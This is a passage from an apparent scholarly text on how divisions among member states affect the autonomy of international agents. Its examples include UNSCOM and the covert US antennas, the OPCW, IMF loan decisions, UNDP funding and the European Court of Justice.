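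Tierney treats this as fidelity to an earlier Council, but a deadlocked Council gives no new orders, so an agent with a broad mandate can hardly ever be unfaithful, however far the members' wishes have moved since. A more useful test is whether the united Council of 1991 would have approved of what UNSCOM did later. It probably would have, because UNSCOM expanded its methods much more than its task. It was allowed to request secret intelligence, so it needed people to analyse it, and its job of finding hidden weapons gave it reason to study how Iraq hid them.

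Tierney's reading therefore largely holds, but so does the claim that division protected the inspectors. By 1998 several governments wanted gentler inspections but could not get them. UNSCOM followed its mandate, and no single Security Council member could control it.

The inspectors frustrated different members at different times. In the 1990s France and Russia wanted to end the economic sanctions on Iraq, which kept them from trading there and kept Russia from collecting billions in Iraqi debt. The sanctions could not end until the inspectors certified that Iraq had complied, and they never did. In 2003 the United States did not get the report it needed, and Tierney argues that without a resolution it had to bear most of the cost of the war and the occupation. The inspectors' reports do not appear to have served any one rival, but one of their overseers had also found another use for the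 inspectors.

### The antennas in the camera relays

UNSCOM monitored Iraqi factories and laboratories with video cameras, eventually at more than 300 sites. At first its inspectors drove out to collect the tapes. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. Technicians on loan from the US government had built the stations. Gellman (1999) reported that these technicians were intelligence operatives who had hidden antennas in the stations, some of them placed to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders and their troops in the field.

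According to Gellman, neither Rolf Ekeus, who led UNSCOM until 1997, nor his successor, Richard Butler, knew about the antennas. The CIA told their American deputy so that the headquarters staff would not interfere. The intercepted messages concerned ordinary military business, which was of no use to UNSCOM. The United States was also running a separate operation that used commercial scanners to pick up the radio traffic of Iraqis who were hiding things from the inspectors. UNSCOM's leaders knew about the scanners, which helped their search.

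A US official told Gellman that Washington wanted its own channel because it feared losing access to the Iraqi messages if it relied on a multinational body that might not keep working as it had. On this account, the United States could not be sure of controlling the shared agent, so it built a private one inside it.

Gellman's sources were anonymous, and Ekeus doubted the story, saying that Iraqi technicians had regularly taken the relay stations apart and should have noticed anything that did not belong. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reported that officials admitted in January 1999 that the United States received intelligence from the inspectors, but called it a byproduct of the inspectors' mission. After Gellman's article appeared in March, the US government would neither confirm nor deny the antennas. Tierney, writing nine years later, accepts that there was credible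 evidence of American listening devices.

This was an unusual kind of capture, because the Americans used UNSCOM's access to Iraq but left its judgement alone. Gellman does not suggest that they used the antennas to dictate its findings. They could use its access because UNSCOM depended on governments for technicians, equipment and intelligence. The rule that prevented the United States from instructing the inspectors did not stop it from using them in this way, because a government could lend a technician without a Council vote.

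Tierney concedes in a footnote that the episode shows the limit of analyzing only formal lines of authority. He adds that the Council then fired UNSCOM and designed its successor, UNMOVIC, to prevent "this type of agency slack". But "slack" is the wrong word, because a principal committed the misconduct. The spying was also not the only reason the Council replaced UNSCOM. Iraq had shut the inspectors out since December 1998, when the United States and Britain bombed it, and the Council needed another year to agree on UNMOVIC. The United States and Britain had to accept looser sanctions to get inspectors back into Iraq.

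The spying did influence the redesign. According to Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, a panel that reviewed the inspections in March 1999 wanted UN employees to replace experts on loan from governments wherever possible, and wanted the monitoring to serve only the Council's resolutions. Gellman's findings suggest that Iraq was right to complain of espionage, as it had for years, and that the United States and UNSCOM were right to blame intrusive inspections on Iraqi concealment.

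### A veto on ending things

The veto protected the inspectors' mandate as well as their methods. A permanent member of the Security Council can veto a new measure, but it can also stop the Council from ending a measure already adopted with no end date. David Caron, an American lawyer, called this second use the *reverse veto* in a 1993 article on the Council's legitimacy.

The Security Council imposed sanctions on Iraq in August 1990 and set no date for their end. By the late 1990s France, Russia and China wanted to relax them, but the United States could keep them in force by itself. In 1998 the US Secretary of State, Madeleine Albright, suggested that they might continue indefinitely. Tierney notes that this left Saddam Hussein with no incentive to cooperate with the inspectors. This reverse veto thus kept UNSCOM's mandate formally in force while making it harder to carry out. The general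 trade sanctions ended only in May 2003, after Saddam had lost power.

UNMOVIC also kept its mandate for four years after it had nothing left to inspect. Its inspectors left Iraq just before the invasion and never went back. The Council ended the mandate in June 2007 by 14 votes to none, with Russia abstaining, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Terminates Weapons Inspectors' Mandate in Iraq by Vote of 14-0-1* (2007). Russia had wanted the inspectors to certify first that Iraq had no banned weapons, and its veto would have kept UNMOVIC in place. Heinlein reported at the time that the Russian ambassador said the Council had met enough of Russia's requirements for it to let the resolution pass.

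Caron discussed two remedies. The Council can put an end date in the original resolution or include an easier voting rule for ending the measure. With an end date, the measure expires unless the Council renews it, so any permanent member can end it by vetoing its renewal.

In August 2015, with Russian and American support, the UN Security Council created the Joint Investigative Mechanism to identify who had carried out chemical attacks in Syria. The UN ran it with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), and its mandate would expire unless the Council renewed it. In 2016 the Mechanism blamed the Syrian government, a Russian ally, for three chlorine attacks and the group Islamic State for one mustard gas attack. The Council renewed the mandate that November for one more year.

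The next renewal failed on 24 October 2017, when Russia vetoed a one-year extension that had 11 votes in favour. Bolivia also voted against it, while China and Kazakhstan abstained, according to the United Nations. Two days later the investigators reported that the Syrian government was responsible for a sarin attack in April that had killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. Russia rejected the findings and demanded substantial reform of the investigation, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe*.

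On 16 November Russia vetoed a US draft. This was the tenth time it had blocked Council action on Syria since the conflict began, according to UN News' *Security Council again fails to extend panel investigating use of chemical weapons*. A rival text from Bolivia, which Russia supported, got only four votes. The next day Japan proposed extending the mandate by just 30 days, to give members time to discuss how the investigation should work. The proposal received 12 votes in favour, with Russia and Bolivia against and China abstaining (United Nations, 2017). The mandate ran out at midnight.

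The inspectors in Iraq and the investigators in Syria worked for the same Council under the same voting rule, and in both cases the permanent members fell out after agreeing on the mandate. But the Iraq mandates continued until the Council voted to end them, while the Syrian one expired unless the Council voted to renew it. If UNSCOM's mandate had come up for renewal every year, Russia or France could have vetoed it in the late 1990s, and the United States could have vetoed UNMOVIC's in early 2003. If the Syrian investigation had had no end date, Russia would have needed nine votes and the consent of the United States, Britain and France to stop it, and it never had the support of more than three other governments.

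The Council may still have been right to set an end date. Russia voted for the investigation in 2015 and might well have vetoed one that it could not later stop. The deadline also seems to have had little effect on the investigators, who blamed Syria three weeks before their mandate was due to expire, although they knew Russia could end their work. Other investigators might be more cautious in the same position.

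### An inspectorate without a veto

No government has a veto in the OPCW, which oversees the international ban on chemical weapons. Its 41-member Executive Council needs the votes of two-thirds of all its members to make important decisions, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. All member states belong to its Conference, where a decision needs only two-thirds of the votes cast, not counting abstentions.

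José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, lost his job because of this difference. He had been the organisation's director-general since 1997, and in 2000 the members unanimously gave him a second term. Early in 2002 the US government began a campaign to remove him, accusing him of mismanaging the finances and taking ill-considered initiatives. Bustani said the US wanted him out because he had been trying to persuade Iraq to join the treaty, which would have brought OPCW inspectors there and weakened the American case for war. Both explanations could be true. The organisation was short of money, partly because several members had paid late.

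The United States first tried to remove Bustani through the Executive Council. In March, 17 members supported a motion of no confidence, 5 opposed it and 18 abstained, so it fell short of the 28 votes it needed. The United States then asked for a special session of the Conference and warned that it might withhold its contribution, which was 22 per cent of the budget. On 22 April the Conference dismissed Bustani by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Fewer than half of the governments taking part, and about a third of all members, voted to dismiss him, but they made up 87 per cent of the votes cast.

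In 2002, the United States removed an official by moving the question from one body to another, where abstentions could no longer block the decision. It had done something similar in 1960, when it took the Congo operation from the Security Council to the General Assembly, though that move protected an official.

Blix, who was then preparing to return to Iraq, was in a much safer position. The US government distrusted him too, but any permanent member could have vetoed a resolution against him. He probably also kept his post because UNMOVIC did not depend on American contributions, and because France and Russia cared more about who inspected Iraq than most governments cared about Bustani.

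When no state has a veto, even a powerful one needs allies to force an official out. In 2005 the United States opposed a third term for ElBaradei as head of the IAEA, whose board also decides without a veto. The United States dropped its objection after finding too little support, and the board reappointed him by consensus.

Bustani took his case to the administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears staff complaints from many international bodies. In 2003 the tribunal ruled that his dismissal was unlawful. The judges reasoned that officials cannot be independent if the members can dismiss them at will, and they awarded him damages and the pay for the rest of his term. The ruling may make members more careful, but it did not return Bustani to his post, which another director-general had by then held for a year.

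In 2018 governments used the Conference to enlarge the OPCW's role. After the Syrian investigation ended, no international body had the task of naming those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The OPCW's inspectors could establish that someone had used a chemical weapon, but not who. In March a nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia and led the call for a special session of the Conference, where it proposed that the OPCW should identify the perpetrators of attacks in Syria and that other member states could ask for its help in finding out who had carried out an attack on their territory. The Conference adopted the proposal on 27 June by 82 votes to 24, with Russia, Iran and Syria among the opponents.

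The Russian government argued that only the Security Council could assign blame, and that the Conference was in effect rewriting the treaty. If the other members had accepted the second argument, Russia would have had a veto, because a single vote against defeats an amendment to the treaty. They treated the matter as an ordinary decision instead. That November, Russia and its supporters opposed the budget that would pay for the new work, but lost again.

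| Decision | For | Against | Votes needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No confidence in Bustani, Executive Council, March 2002 | 17 | 5 | 28 of 41 members | Failed |
| Dismissal of Bustani, Conference, April 2002 | 48 | 7 | 37 of 55 votes cast | Passed |
| Power to identify attackers, Conference, June 2018 | 82 | 24 | 71 of 106 votes cast | Passed |
| Budget for 2019, Conference, November 2018 | 99 | 27 | 84 of 126 votes cast | Passed |

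In 2018, a large majority of the OPCW's bitterly divided members voted to expand its role over the objections of a powerful minority. Britain and its allies proposed the change, and the staff needed the members' permission before the work began, so this was not a case of an agent exploiting divisions among its principals. Under the Security Council's rules, the same disagreement would have blocked the expansion, as it had blocked action seven months earlier.

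The OPCW set up an Investigation and Identification Team to determine who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. In its first four reports, published between 2020 and early 2024, the team held the Syrian air force responsible for attacks in three places and Islamic State responsible for one. Like the inspectors in Iraq, it can report but not punish. The OPCW's Conference of the States Parties could impose limited penalties, and in April 2021 it suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions. Any heavier penalty would have needed the Security Council, where Russia could still veto it.

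Russia's position in the organisation has since weakened. In November 2023 it failed for the first time to win re-election to the Executive Council. Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria fell in December 2024, and the new authorities invited the OPCW to help find and destroy what was left of his chemical weapons. In November 2025 the Conference appointed a Swiss diplomat, Sabrina Dallafior, as director-general from July 2026.

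The 2018 decision has no end date, so she inherits the power to identify attackers without needing the members to renew it, although they still vote on the funding. Outside Syria, that power depends on what a member state requests. In November 2024 the OPCW confirmed that samples from the front line in Ukraine contained CS, a tear gas that the treaty bans as a method of warfare. Ukraine had asked for technical help with the samples, and the OPCW did not say who had used the gas.

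## Does disagreement among member states free the staff of the IMF and aid agencies?

The Security Council has set up only a few inspectorates, and no two worked in the same conditions. International lenders decide on hundreds of loans under much the same rules, and their member governments disagree about only some borrowers. Researchers can therefore compare loans to see whether staff had more freedom when governments disagreed.

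The IMF lends to countries that are running short of foreign currency. *Master or Servant?* (Copelovitch 2008) examines 197 of its short-term loans to 47 middle-income countries between 1984 and 2003. They ranged from 7.1 million special drawing rights, the IMF's unit of account, for Belize in 1984 to 22.8 billion for Brazil in 2002. The borrower's size explains only part of the difference. Each member pays in a quota that reflects the size of its economy and can borrow in proportion to it, yet Argentina's ten loans ranged from 47 to 527 per cent of its quota.

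### How the IMF decides on a loan

IMF officials face a dilemma when a country asks for money. A large loan on easy terms may stop a crisis from spreading, but it may also encourage governments and banks to take bigger risks because they expect another rescue, which economists call *moral hazard*. The IMF can reduce moral hazard by lending less or attaching more conditions, such as a ceiling on public borrowing or the sale of a state-owned company.

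IMF staff, most of them economists, negotiate with the borrower and write the loan proposal. The Executive Board, whose 24 directors represent the member governments, cannot approve a loan without a staff proposal, and it almost never rejects or amends one. When Copelovitch wrote, the five largest shareholders (the United States, Japan, Germany, France and Britain) held about 39 per cent of the votes. A loan formally needs only a simple majority, so the United States, with about 17 per cent, could not veto one. In practice the board avoids votes and seeks a consensus that takes account of members' voting shares. Copelovitch thinks it would hardly ever approve a loan against the wishes of the five, and he treats them as the staff's principal. He calls this common agency, but the five must decide together, which makes them a collective principal.

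The IMF's staff thus have agenda control but need approval before they can lend anything. In the spatial model, disagreement hurts an agent in this position, as it hurt the river director when she had to ask the states first. If the IMF's staff want to lend more than its members do, they should have to settle for smaller loans when the least willing government whose approval they need wants to lend much less than the others. Any freedom the staff have would have to come from something else, such as governments not caring enough about a borrower to read the proposal closely.

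### Conflict, vote trading or staff autonomy

Copelovitch considers three ways that disagreement among the five governments might affect a loan. Governments with little at stake in the borrower may resist a rescue, so those that want it have to accept a smaller loan with more conditions to win their support. He sees such a conflict in the debate before the IMF's 1995 loan to Mexico, which the United States strongly favoured and European governments opposed because of moral hazard. Alternatively, the governments may trade votes, each supporting generous loans to the borrowers the others favour. Or the staff may take advantage of the disagreement to design the loan they prefer.

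| If disagreement leads to | Loans should be | Conditions should be |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict on the board | Smaller | More numerous |
| Vote trading | Larger | Fewer |
| Staff autonomy | What the staff want | What the staff want |

The prediction for staff autonomy is vague because it depends on what the staff want. They may want a loan that fits the borrower's debts and reserves, as economists would, or they may want larger loans with more conditions, which would increase their budget and influence as bureaucrats.

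Whether governments can trade votes depends on how the gains from a loan compare with the losses. Suppose each of the five has one favourite borrower. With a generous loan to that borrower, the government that favours it gains 10 and the other four lose 2 each. If the board considers each loan separately, four governments oppose every one. If it approves all five, each government gains 10 and loses 8, a net gain of 2. If the loss per loan were 3, each would lose 12 to gain 10, so all five would do better to refuse every loan. Crises also happen years apart, so a government that votes for another's favourite today has to trust the others to support its own when that borrower runs out of money.

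Copelovitch reports signs of such exchanges in the board's minutes on Mexico and South Korea. Breen (2010), in *Domestic Interests, International Bargaining, and IMF Lending*, also tries to explain why similar borrowers receive very different loans, and attributes the differences largely to domestic political conflict.

Copelovitch hypothesizes that the effect of disagreement depends on how much the five care about the borrower. If the borrower matters to them, they will bargain with one another, and disagreement will lead to conflict or vote trading (he doesn't predict which). If the borrower matters little, they won't bother to supervise the staff, and disagreement will give the staff room to act.

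### Measuring interest and disagreement

To test this, he built two sets of figures for preference intensity and preference heterogeneity. One set uses the money that each country's banks have lent to the borrower, since those banks stand to lose if it defaults. The total for all five countries measures intensity, or how much the governments care. The *coefficient of variation*, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, as a percentage, measures heterogeneity, or how much they disagree. If each country's banks have lent 10 billion dollars, the coefficient is 0. If one country's banks have lent all 50 billion, it is about 224, the maximum for five countries. It would also be 224 if one country's banks had lent 50 million and the others nothing, so the coefficient is informative only alongside the total.

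Uneven bank lending is an imperfect measure of disagreement. A government whose banks have lent nothing may oppose a rescue or be indifferent to it, and the lending figures do not show which. The difference matters because an indifferent government will support the rescue in return for a small concession, whereas a hostile one will want a smaller loan.

Copelovitch's other set of figures comes from votes in the UN General Assembly. He scores how similarly the borrower and each of the five governments vote, then uses the average score to measure how much the five care about the borrower and the coefficient of variation to measure their disagreement. Most of these votes are symbolic, and two governments may vote alike without caring much about each other, so a high average is weak evidence that the five would make a special effort to help the borrower.

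Measured disagreement also tends to rise when measured interest falls, even if the five governments have not moved apart, because the coefficient of variation divides the spread of the similarity scores by their mean. Suppose the scores, on a scale from 0 to 2, are 1.6, 1.2, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.0. Their coefficient of variation is about 20. If the borrower then drifts away from all five governments and every score drops by 0.6, the gaps between the scores stay the same but the coefficient doubles to 39.

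### What happened to the size of loans

Copelovitch found that IMF loans were smaller when bank lending was more uneven and larger when UN voting was more uneven. He interprets the first effect as conflict on the board and the second as vote trading. He allowed for the borrower's debts, growth, income and domestic politics, the money the IMF had available, and differences between countries that borrow and those that don't. His summary statistics for loan size cover 177 loans.

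Both effects appeared only when the five cared a good deal about the borrower, roughly in the upper half of the range. In the lower half, neither kind of disagreement detectably changed the size of the loan. Copelovitch infers that the staff had more autonomy in those cases and followed economic criteria.

The results for borrowers that mattered to the five are good evidence that no single government ran the IMF. They are weaker evidence for his explanation, because he had allowed for either conflict or vote trading, so a change in either direction would have counted as support. He does not explain why governments would quarrel over money but trade favours over diplomacy. Neither total bank lending nor average voting similarity had a consistent effect of its own on loan size, but loans were larger when American, German or French banks held a larger share of the five countries' lending to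 the borrower.

### Does the missing effect show staff autonomy?

The claim about autonomy rests on the loans where disagreement made no difference. Copelovitch expected disagreement to free the staff when the five governments cared little about the borrower. If it had, one would expect these loans to differ according to how much the governments disagreed. If the staff were freer with these borrowers, it was probably because the governments weren't paying attention, and the staff might have been just as free if all five had agreed completely.

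Whether the staff were freer is also uncertain. The five may have let economic criteria decide the loans they had no special interest in, in which case they had granted the staff discretion that they could take back. The staff may have left out anything they expected the board to reject. Other members, who held some 61 per cent of the votes, may also have intervened, since a borrower that matters little to Japan or France may matter a great deal to its neighbours. Or the measure may have failed, because when banks have lent very little in total, a single small loan can move the coefficient of variation from one end of its range to the other.

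A more direct test would compare how closely loans followed economic figures for important and unimportant borrowers. If the staff's judgement takes over when governments lose interest, debts and growth should explain more of the variation in loans to unimportant borrowers than in loans to important ones. Copelovitch gives these figures the same weight in every case, so his analysis cannot show whether this happens. Researchers could also look for times when the IMF changed its managing director while the governments' interests stayed the same.

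Copelovitch found that the IMF made smaller loans in years when governments were reviewing the quotas. This is evidence against some economists' argument that staff who are free to do so lend more during these reviews, to use up the IMF's money and show that it needs more. Staff who wanted to expand their budget either did not use this tactic or could not get it past the board.

### What happened to the conditions

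Copelovitch also counted the conditions attached to each loan. A borrower has to carry out *prior actions* before it receives any money and meet *performance criteria* to go on receiving it. Missing a *benchmark* or *target* does not automatically stop the payments. The average loan had about three prior actions, between six and seven performance criteria, and about four benchmarks or targets.

The pattern for loan conditions was the reverse of the one for loan size. When the five cared a lot about the borrower, their disagreement had no detectable effect on the number of conditions. When they cared little, loans had fewer performance criteria if bank lending was uneven, and fewer benchmarks and targets if UN voting was uneven. Neither kind of disagreement affected prior actions or the total number of conditions.

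These findings fit poorly with the autonomy account. Staff who wanted influence would have added conditions when the shareholders disagreed, but the number of conditions fell. Copelovitch thinks the governments were trading favours over borrowers that mattered little to the group, which is plausible because a government with a small stake can easily get its way if no one else minds. But if he is right, governments were shaping loan terms in the same cases where he infers from loan sizes that the staff had taken over.

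Both effects may also deserve little weight. He compared two measures of disagreement with four counts of conditions, and only two of the eight combinations produced a clear result, each over only part of the range. Chance could account for some of these results.

Copelovitch changed his emphasis between versions of the study. An earlier draft of *Master or Servant?* had "Agency Slack" in its subtitle and presented the extent of staff autonomy as its main finding. The 2008 subtitle refers to common agency instead. In the 2010 journal article, which uses the same 197 loans, he argued that disagreement leads to conflict or vote trading under some conditions and lets the staff exploit slack under others. The evidence in the 2008 analysis supports bargaining among governments much more strongly than it supports slack.

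### American influence or shared influence?

If one government controls the board, it hardly matters whether the others disagree. Many scholars believe the United States controls the IMF in this way, because countries that vote with it at the UN seem to get better terms. Copelovitch and Powers (2021), in *Do We Really Know What We Think We Know About the Politics of IMF Lending?*, tested this belief using measures other than UN votes of how close two countries are.

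Copelovitch and Powers criticise UN voting as a measure of alignment between countries because the resolutions change every year, so two countries' positions may appear to diverge when only the agenda has changed. Some governments also vote with the United States because they fear losing American aid. Copelovitch and Powers therefore also look at which treaties countries have joined and which international organisations they belong to. These commitments last longer and require more of a government than a vote on a resolution. But the treaties a country joins mostly reflect its economic ties, especially trade, and shared membership of an organisation does not indicate whether one country would help another in a crisis.

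Their data cover up to 159 countries between 1974 and 2014. For each measure, they compared a borrower's distance from the United States with its distance from the average of the five largest shareholders. The table shows how IMF lending changed when that distance grew by one standard deviation. The conditions are a weighted count, and a dash means they found no statistically detectable change.

| Distance measured by | Distance from | Chance of a new loan programme | Size of programme | Conditions |
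|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN voting | United States | 3 points lower | – | 10 more |
| UN voting | The five | 5 points lower | – | – |
| Treaties | United States | 6 points higher | About 60% larger | 10 more |
| Treaties | The five | – | – | 12 more |
| Organisations | United States | – | – | – |
| Organisations | The five | – | About 35% smaller | – |
| Organisations that can intervene in disputes or enforce decisions | United States | – | – | 26 more |
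| Organisations that can intervene in disputes or enforce decisions | The five | – | – | 26 more |

If the United States rewarded its friends, politically distant countries should receive fewer and smaller loans with more conditions. Only the results for conditions fit this prediction with any consistency. On the treaty measure, countries far from the United States were more likely to get a loan, and got larger ones. The averages for the five explained the IMF's decisions about as well as the American figures did, but both often explained them poorly.

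American influence is difficult to separate from that of the other four, because all five tend to be close to the same borrowers. In Copelovitch's earlier data, the correlations between their UN voting similarities with borrowers ranged from 0.75 to 0.94. When all five favour a borrower and it receives a generous loan, the United States may have imposed its will, or the five may have agreed. Cases in which they disagreed are more informative. In 1989 Mexico asked for a 40 per cent increase in its loan, and the American government strongly supported the request. Britain and Germany opposed it, and the board put it off.

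Copelovitch and Powers looked for more such cases by comparing how close the United States was to each borrower with how close the other four were. If the United States could get its way alone, borrowers close to it should have done well even when the others were less close to them. Copelovitch and Powers usually found no such effect. The exception was loan size, when they measured closeness by shared membership in organisations. A borrower far from the United States got a smaller loan if the other four were closer to that borrower, but distance from the United States made no difference if all five were equally far away. So the United States may be able to shrink a loan that the others would like to be larger. This is roughly what we would expect from a board that works by consensus, since a reluctant member can hold out for less. Copelovitch and Powers do not treat the result as general,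 because it depended on which measure they used.

IMF loan figures may also understate the role of the United States. The US central bank can lend dollars directly to other central banks through swap lines, as it did with Mexico, Brazil and Singapore during the financial crisis of 2007–10. A country with such a line may never need to ask the IMF for help, so some of the countries the United States favours could be missing from the loan data.

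### Who speaks first in the boardroom?

Records of board meetings are more direct evidence of what governments want from the IMF than UN votes and bank loans, because they are closer to the decision itself. In *Board games*, Forster, Kentikelenis and Seabrooke used transcripts of 3,111 discussions of low- and middle-income countries between 1995 and 2015. They counted a government as leading a meeting if its representative was both among the first five speakers and among the 20% of participants who spoke longest.

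The United States led almost half of these meetings in 1995 but fewer than a tenth in 2015. None of the other four large shareholders took its place, although France and Britain increasingly coordinated, issuing more than 120 joint statements between 2005 and 2015. When the United States led a meeting on a loan programme, or backed views its allies had already expressed, the programme had about 5 more binding conditions than one would otherwise expect. The average programme had 22. The difference lasted for several years.

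The staff write the proposal before the meeting, so a speech at the meeting can hardly have caused the proposal's conditions. American officials may have asked for those conditions in earlier, informal talks, as Forster and colleagues suggest, or strict programmes may have attracted the officials' attention. The study controls for debt, inflation and other economic figures, but both the staff and the American government may worry about a troubled borrower for reasons these figures don't reflect.

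IMF programmes had fewer conditions when the United States was quiet. One might expect more if the staff had used the decline in American leadership to expand their control over borrowers. Silence is also hard to interpret. A former IMF director told the researchers that the United States could let three or four other countries make its case and then speak at the end. A government may also say little because it is satisfied, or because it doesn't care. Transcripts can show who tries to steer a discussion, but they are a poor guide to how much the members disagree, especially if the members have settled their differences beforehand.

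### The governments outside the big five

Research on development banks such as the World Bank suggests that staff sometimes appear autonomous only because researchers have counted too few principals. The banks greatly increased their lending for health, education and safety nets after 1985, although the great powers' preferences on social policy hardly changed between 1980 and 2000. A researcher who counted only the great powers as the principal would conclude that the staff had moved into social policy on their own initiative.

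Lyne, Nielson and Tierney (2009), in *Controlling Coalitions*, analysed more than 10,000 loans from 1980 to 2000 using the preferences of all member states, weighted by their votes. These preferences were significantly related to what the banks lent for. On this account, new coalitions of governments were behind the expansion, and the staff were largely doing what their boards wanted.

Lending can change even when the great powers' preferences do not. Suppose the great powers hold 40 per cent of the votes and want 30 per cent of lending to go to social projects, while the other members want 20 per cent. If lending follows the vote-weighted average, social projects receive 24 per cent. If the other members come to want 50 per cent, that share rises to 42 per cent. A researcher who tracks only the great powers will see an 18-point rise in the social share that no principal appears to have asked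 for.

A weighted average only approximates how a board works, because it gives every member some influence, whereas a winning coalition can ignore the governments it doesn't need. The correlation also doesn't show who persuaded whom. Bank economists may have convinced governments that schools and clinics were good investments, in which case the members would have wanted the new lending partly because of the staff. To rule this out, we would need to know that the governments' views changed before the staff began to promote social lending. Even so, the study undermines the usual evidence that a bank has escaped its members' control, which is that its lending has changed while the views of its most powerful members have not.

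### Divided donors at the UN Development Programme

Governments on a lending board decide together, whereas donors who give earmarked money to the UN Development Programme (UNDP) are multiple principals who do not have to. Reinsberg and Heinzel's *Donor heterogeneity and the performance of International Organizations* studies disagreement among these donors. Because the group of donors differs from one UNDP project to another, the paper can compare projects run by the same organisation under more and less divided donors. This is hard to do with the IMF because its board has the same large shareholders for every loan.

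They distinguish three kinds of difference between donors: in political interests, in ideology and in the institutional constraints under which they operate. These could have different effects, which a single measure of heterogeneity would not separate. Two donors with the same aims but different budget rules at home may ask for two sets of accounts, which adds to the staff's work without giving them any freedom. If donors disagree about what the project is for, they may leave the staff to decide, or each may insist on conditions that the other dislikes.

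Reinsberg and Heinzel tested the effects on 1,500 projects in more than 100 countries between 2010 and 2020, but their conference abstract does not report which differences mattered. Performance is also an imperfect sign of autonomy. A project under divided donors might fail because the staff made little effort, or because they spent their time satisfying contradictory demands. It might also succeed because they ignored the donors and made sensible decisions. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare what the staff did with what each donor had asked for.

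*Core funding and the performance of international organizations* (Heinzel, Reinsberg and Zaccaria, 2024) examines the autonomy that comes from core funding, which is money that donors give without naming a purpose. It covers up to 3,590 UNDP projects in 128 countries between 2004 and 2020. Projects that relied more on core funding were smaller but met more of their objectives, and the areas where they took place scored higher on an index of income, health and education. This fits *Earmarked funding and the control-performance trade-off in international development organizations* (Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg, 2023), which found worse performance and lower cost-effectiveness with earmarked money across 7,571 projects at several agencies.

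Core funding gives UNDP's staff more discretion whether or not the donors agree, so these studies don't test the effect of disagreement. They also don't fully establish that this discretion improved the projects, because staff may choose to spend core money on projects they already expect to succeed.

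## Do courts and national agencies gain room when lawmakers are divided?

IMF staff need the board's approval before they can lend, so disagreement among governments can hold them up as easily as free them. A court needs no such approval, and its ruling stands until lawmakers assemble the votes to *override* it by passing a new law or amending a treaty. Courts therefore provide a clearer test of the claim that division weakens control. If the stable range protects judges, they should rule more freely when lawmakers are far from agreeing on an override and more cautiously when an override is close.

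Judges also have to consider that a government that loses a case may refuse to obey, since a court has no police of its own. A single government can defy a ruling, while overriding one takes a coalition. Disagreement among governments may therefore protect judges from an override but still leave them exposed to defiance, because a government that defies a ruling is safer if some of the others agree with it.

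### Do governments' briefs sway European judges?

Carrubba, Gabel and Hankla (2008), in *Judicial Behavior under Political Constraints*, looked for both threats in some 3,176 legal issues that the European Court of Justice decided between 1987 and 1997. Because one case can raise several issues, they recorded each issue separately and noted whether the judges sided with the plaintiff. To measure what each government wanted, they used the written briefs that governments may send the court in cases to which they are not parties.

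They weighted each brief by the number of votes that the government filing it had in the Council of Ministers. For most of the period, the Council had twelve members with a total of 76 votes, and a qualified majority required 54. If Germany (10 votes), Spain (8) and Denmark (3) backed the plaintiff and Ireland (3) backed the defendant, the plaintiff had a net support of 18 votes.

The plaintiff was more likely to win as its net support grew, and the effect was generally stronger when one of the parties was a government. Carrubba and colleagues attribute the effect to judges' fear of being overridden, and its greater strength in cases involving a government to their fear of being defied. When most other governments have sided against a government, they are likely to press it to comply if it loses, so the judges can rule against it with more confidence.

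The results differed by type of case. In infringement proceedings, where the European Commission usually takes a government to court, briefs supporting the plaintiff raised its chances of winning, but briefs supporting the accused government had no detectable effect. This looks more like judges checking whether they have allies than fearing a hostile majority. In cases where a national court had asked for guidance and no government was a party, briefs on each side mattered about equally.

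However, net support does not measure division, because it is zero both when no government has written to the court and when governments with 30 votes on each side have done so. The finding that judges lean towards the better-supported side therefore doesn't show whether they follow their own views more when governments are split. To test that, a researcher would also need to know what the judges would have preferred.

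Stone Sweet and Brunell (2012), in *The European Court of Justice, State Noncompliance, and the Politics of Override*, analysed the same data and concluded that the threat of override was not credible. The voting rules make this plausible. Governments can override the court's interpretation of a treaty only by revising the treaty, which Pollack called the "nuclear option". A qualified majority may be enough to override its interpretation of ordinary legislation, but the Commission normally has to propose the change first, and it often agrees with the court. The three governments in the example above would be 33 votes short of a qualified majority even if they all wanted to reverse a ruling.

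Stone Sweet and Brunell also argue that defiance does not paralyse the legal system but helps it grow, because each time a government breaks European law, someone has a reason to sue, and each lawsuit gives judges another chance to develop the law. In a related paper, *How the European Legal System Works*, they describe "majoritarian activism", in which a court adopts a standard that most member states already accept. On this account, judges learn from briefs what most governments consider reasonable, and they may follow the majority without fearing it.

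Carrubba, Gabel and Hankla replied in the same journal issue with *Understanding the Role of the European Court of Justice in European Integration*, rejecting both the criticism of their theory and the new reading of their evidence. The dispute is hard to settle with these data because both sides expect rulings to agree with the briefs.

Legal merit could also explain why governments' briefs and the court's rulings agree. If the plaintiff has a strong case, more governments may support the plaintiff and the judges may rule the same way, even if neither influences the other. Researchers can partly check this with the opinion of the Advocate General, a member of the court who recommends an outcome before the judges decide. If the briefs still predict rulings among cases where the Advocate General gave the same advice, legal merit is a less likely explanation. But the Advocate General has also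 read the briefs, which may have influenced that advice.

### What judges do when they can't count the votes

Larsson and Naurin (2016), in *Judicial Independence and Political Uncertainty*, start from the fact that judges do not know how governments will react. A few hostile briefs from governments might then matter even when an override is unlikely. Suppose the judges value a broad ruling at 10 and a narrow one at 8, and would count an override as a loss of 20. If they put the chance of an override at 2 per cent, the broad ruling is worth 9.4 on average, so they choose it. If hostile briefs raise their estimate to 10 per cent, the broad ruling is worth only 7, so they choose the narrow one, even though they still think governments would probably do nothing.

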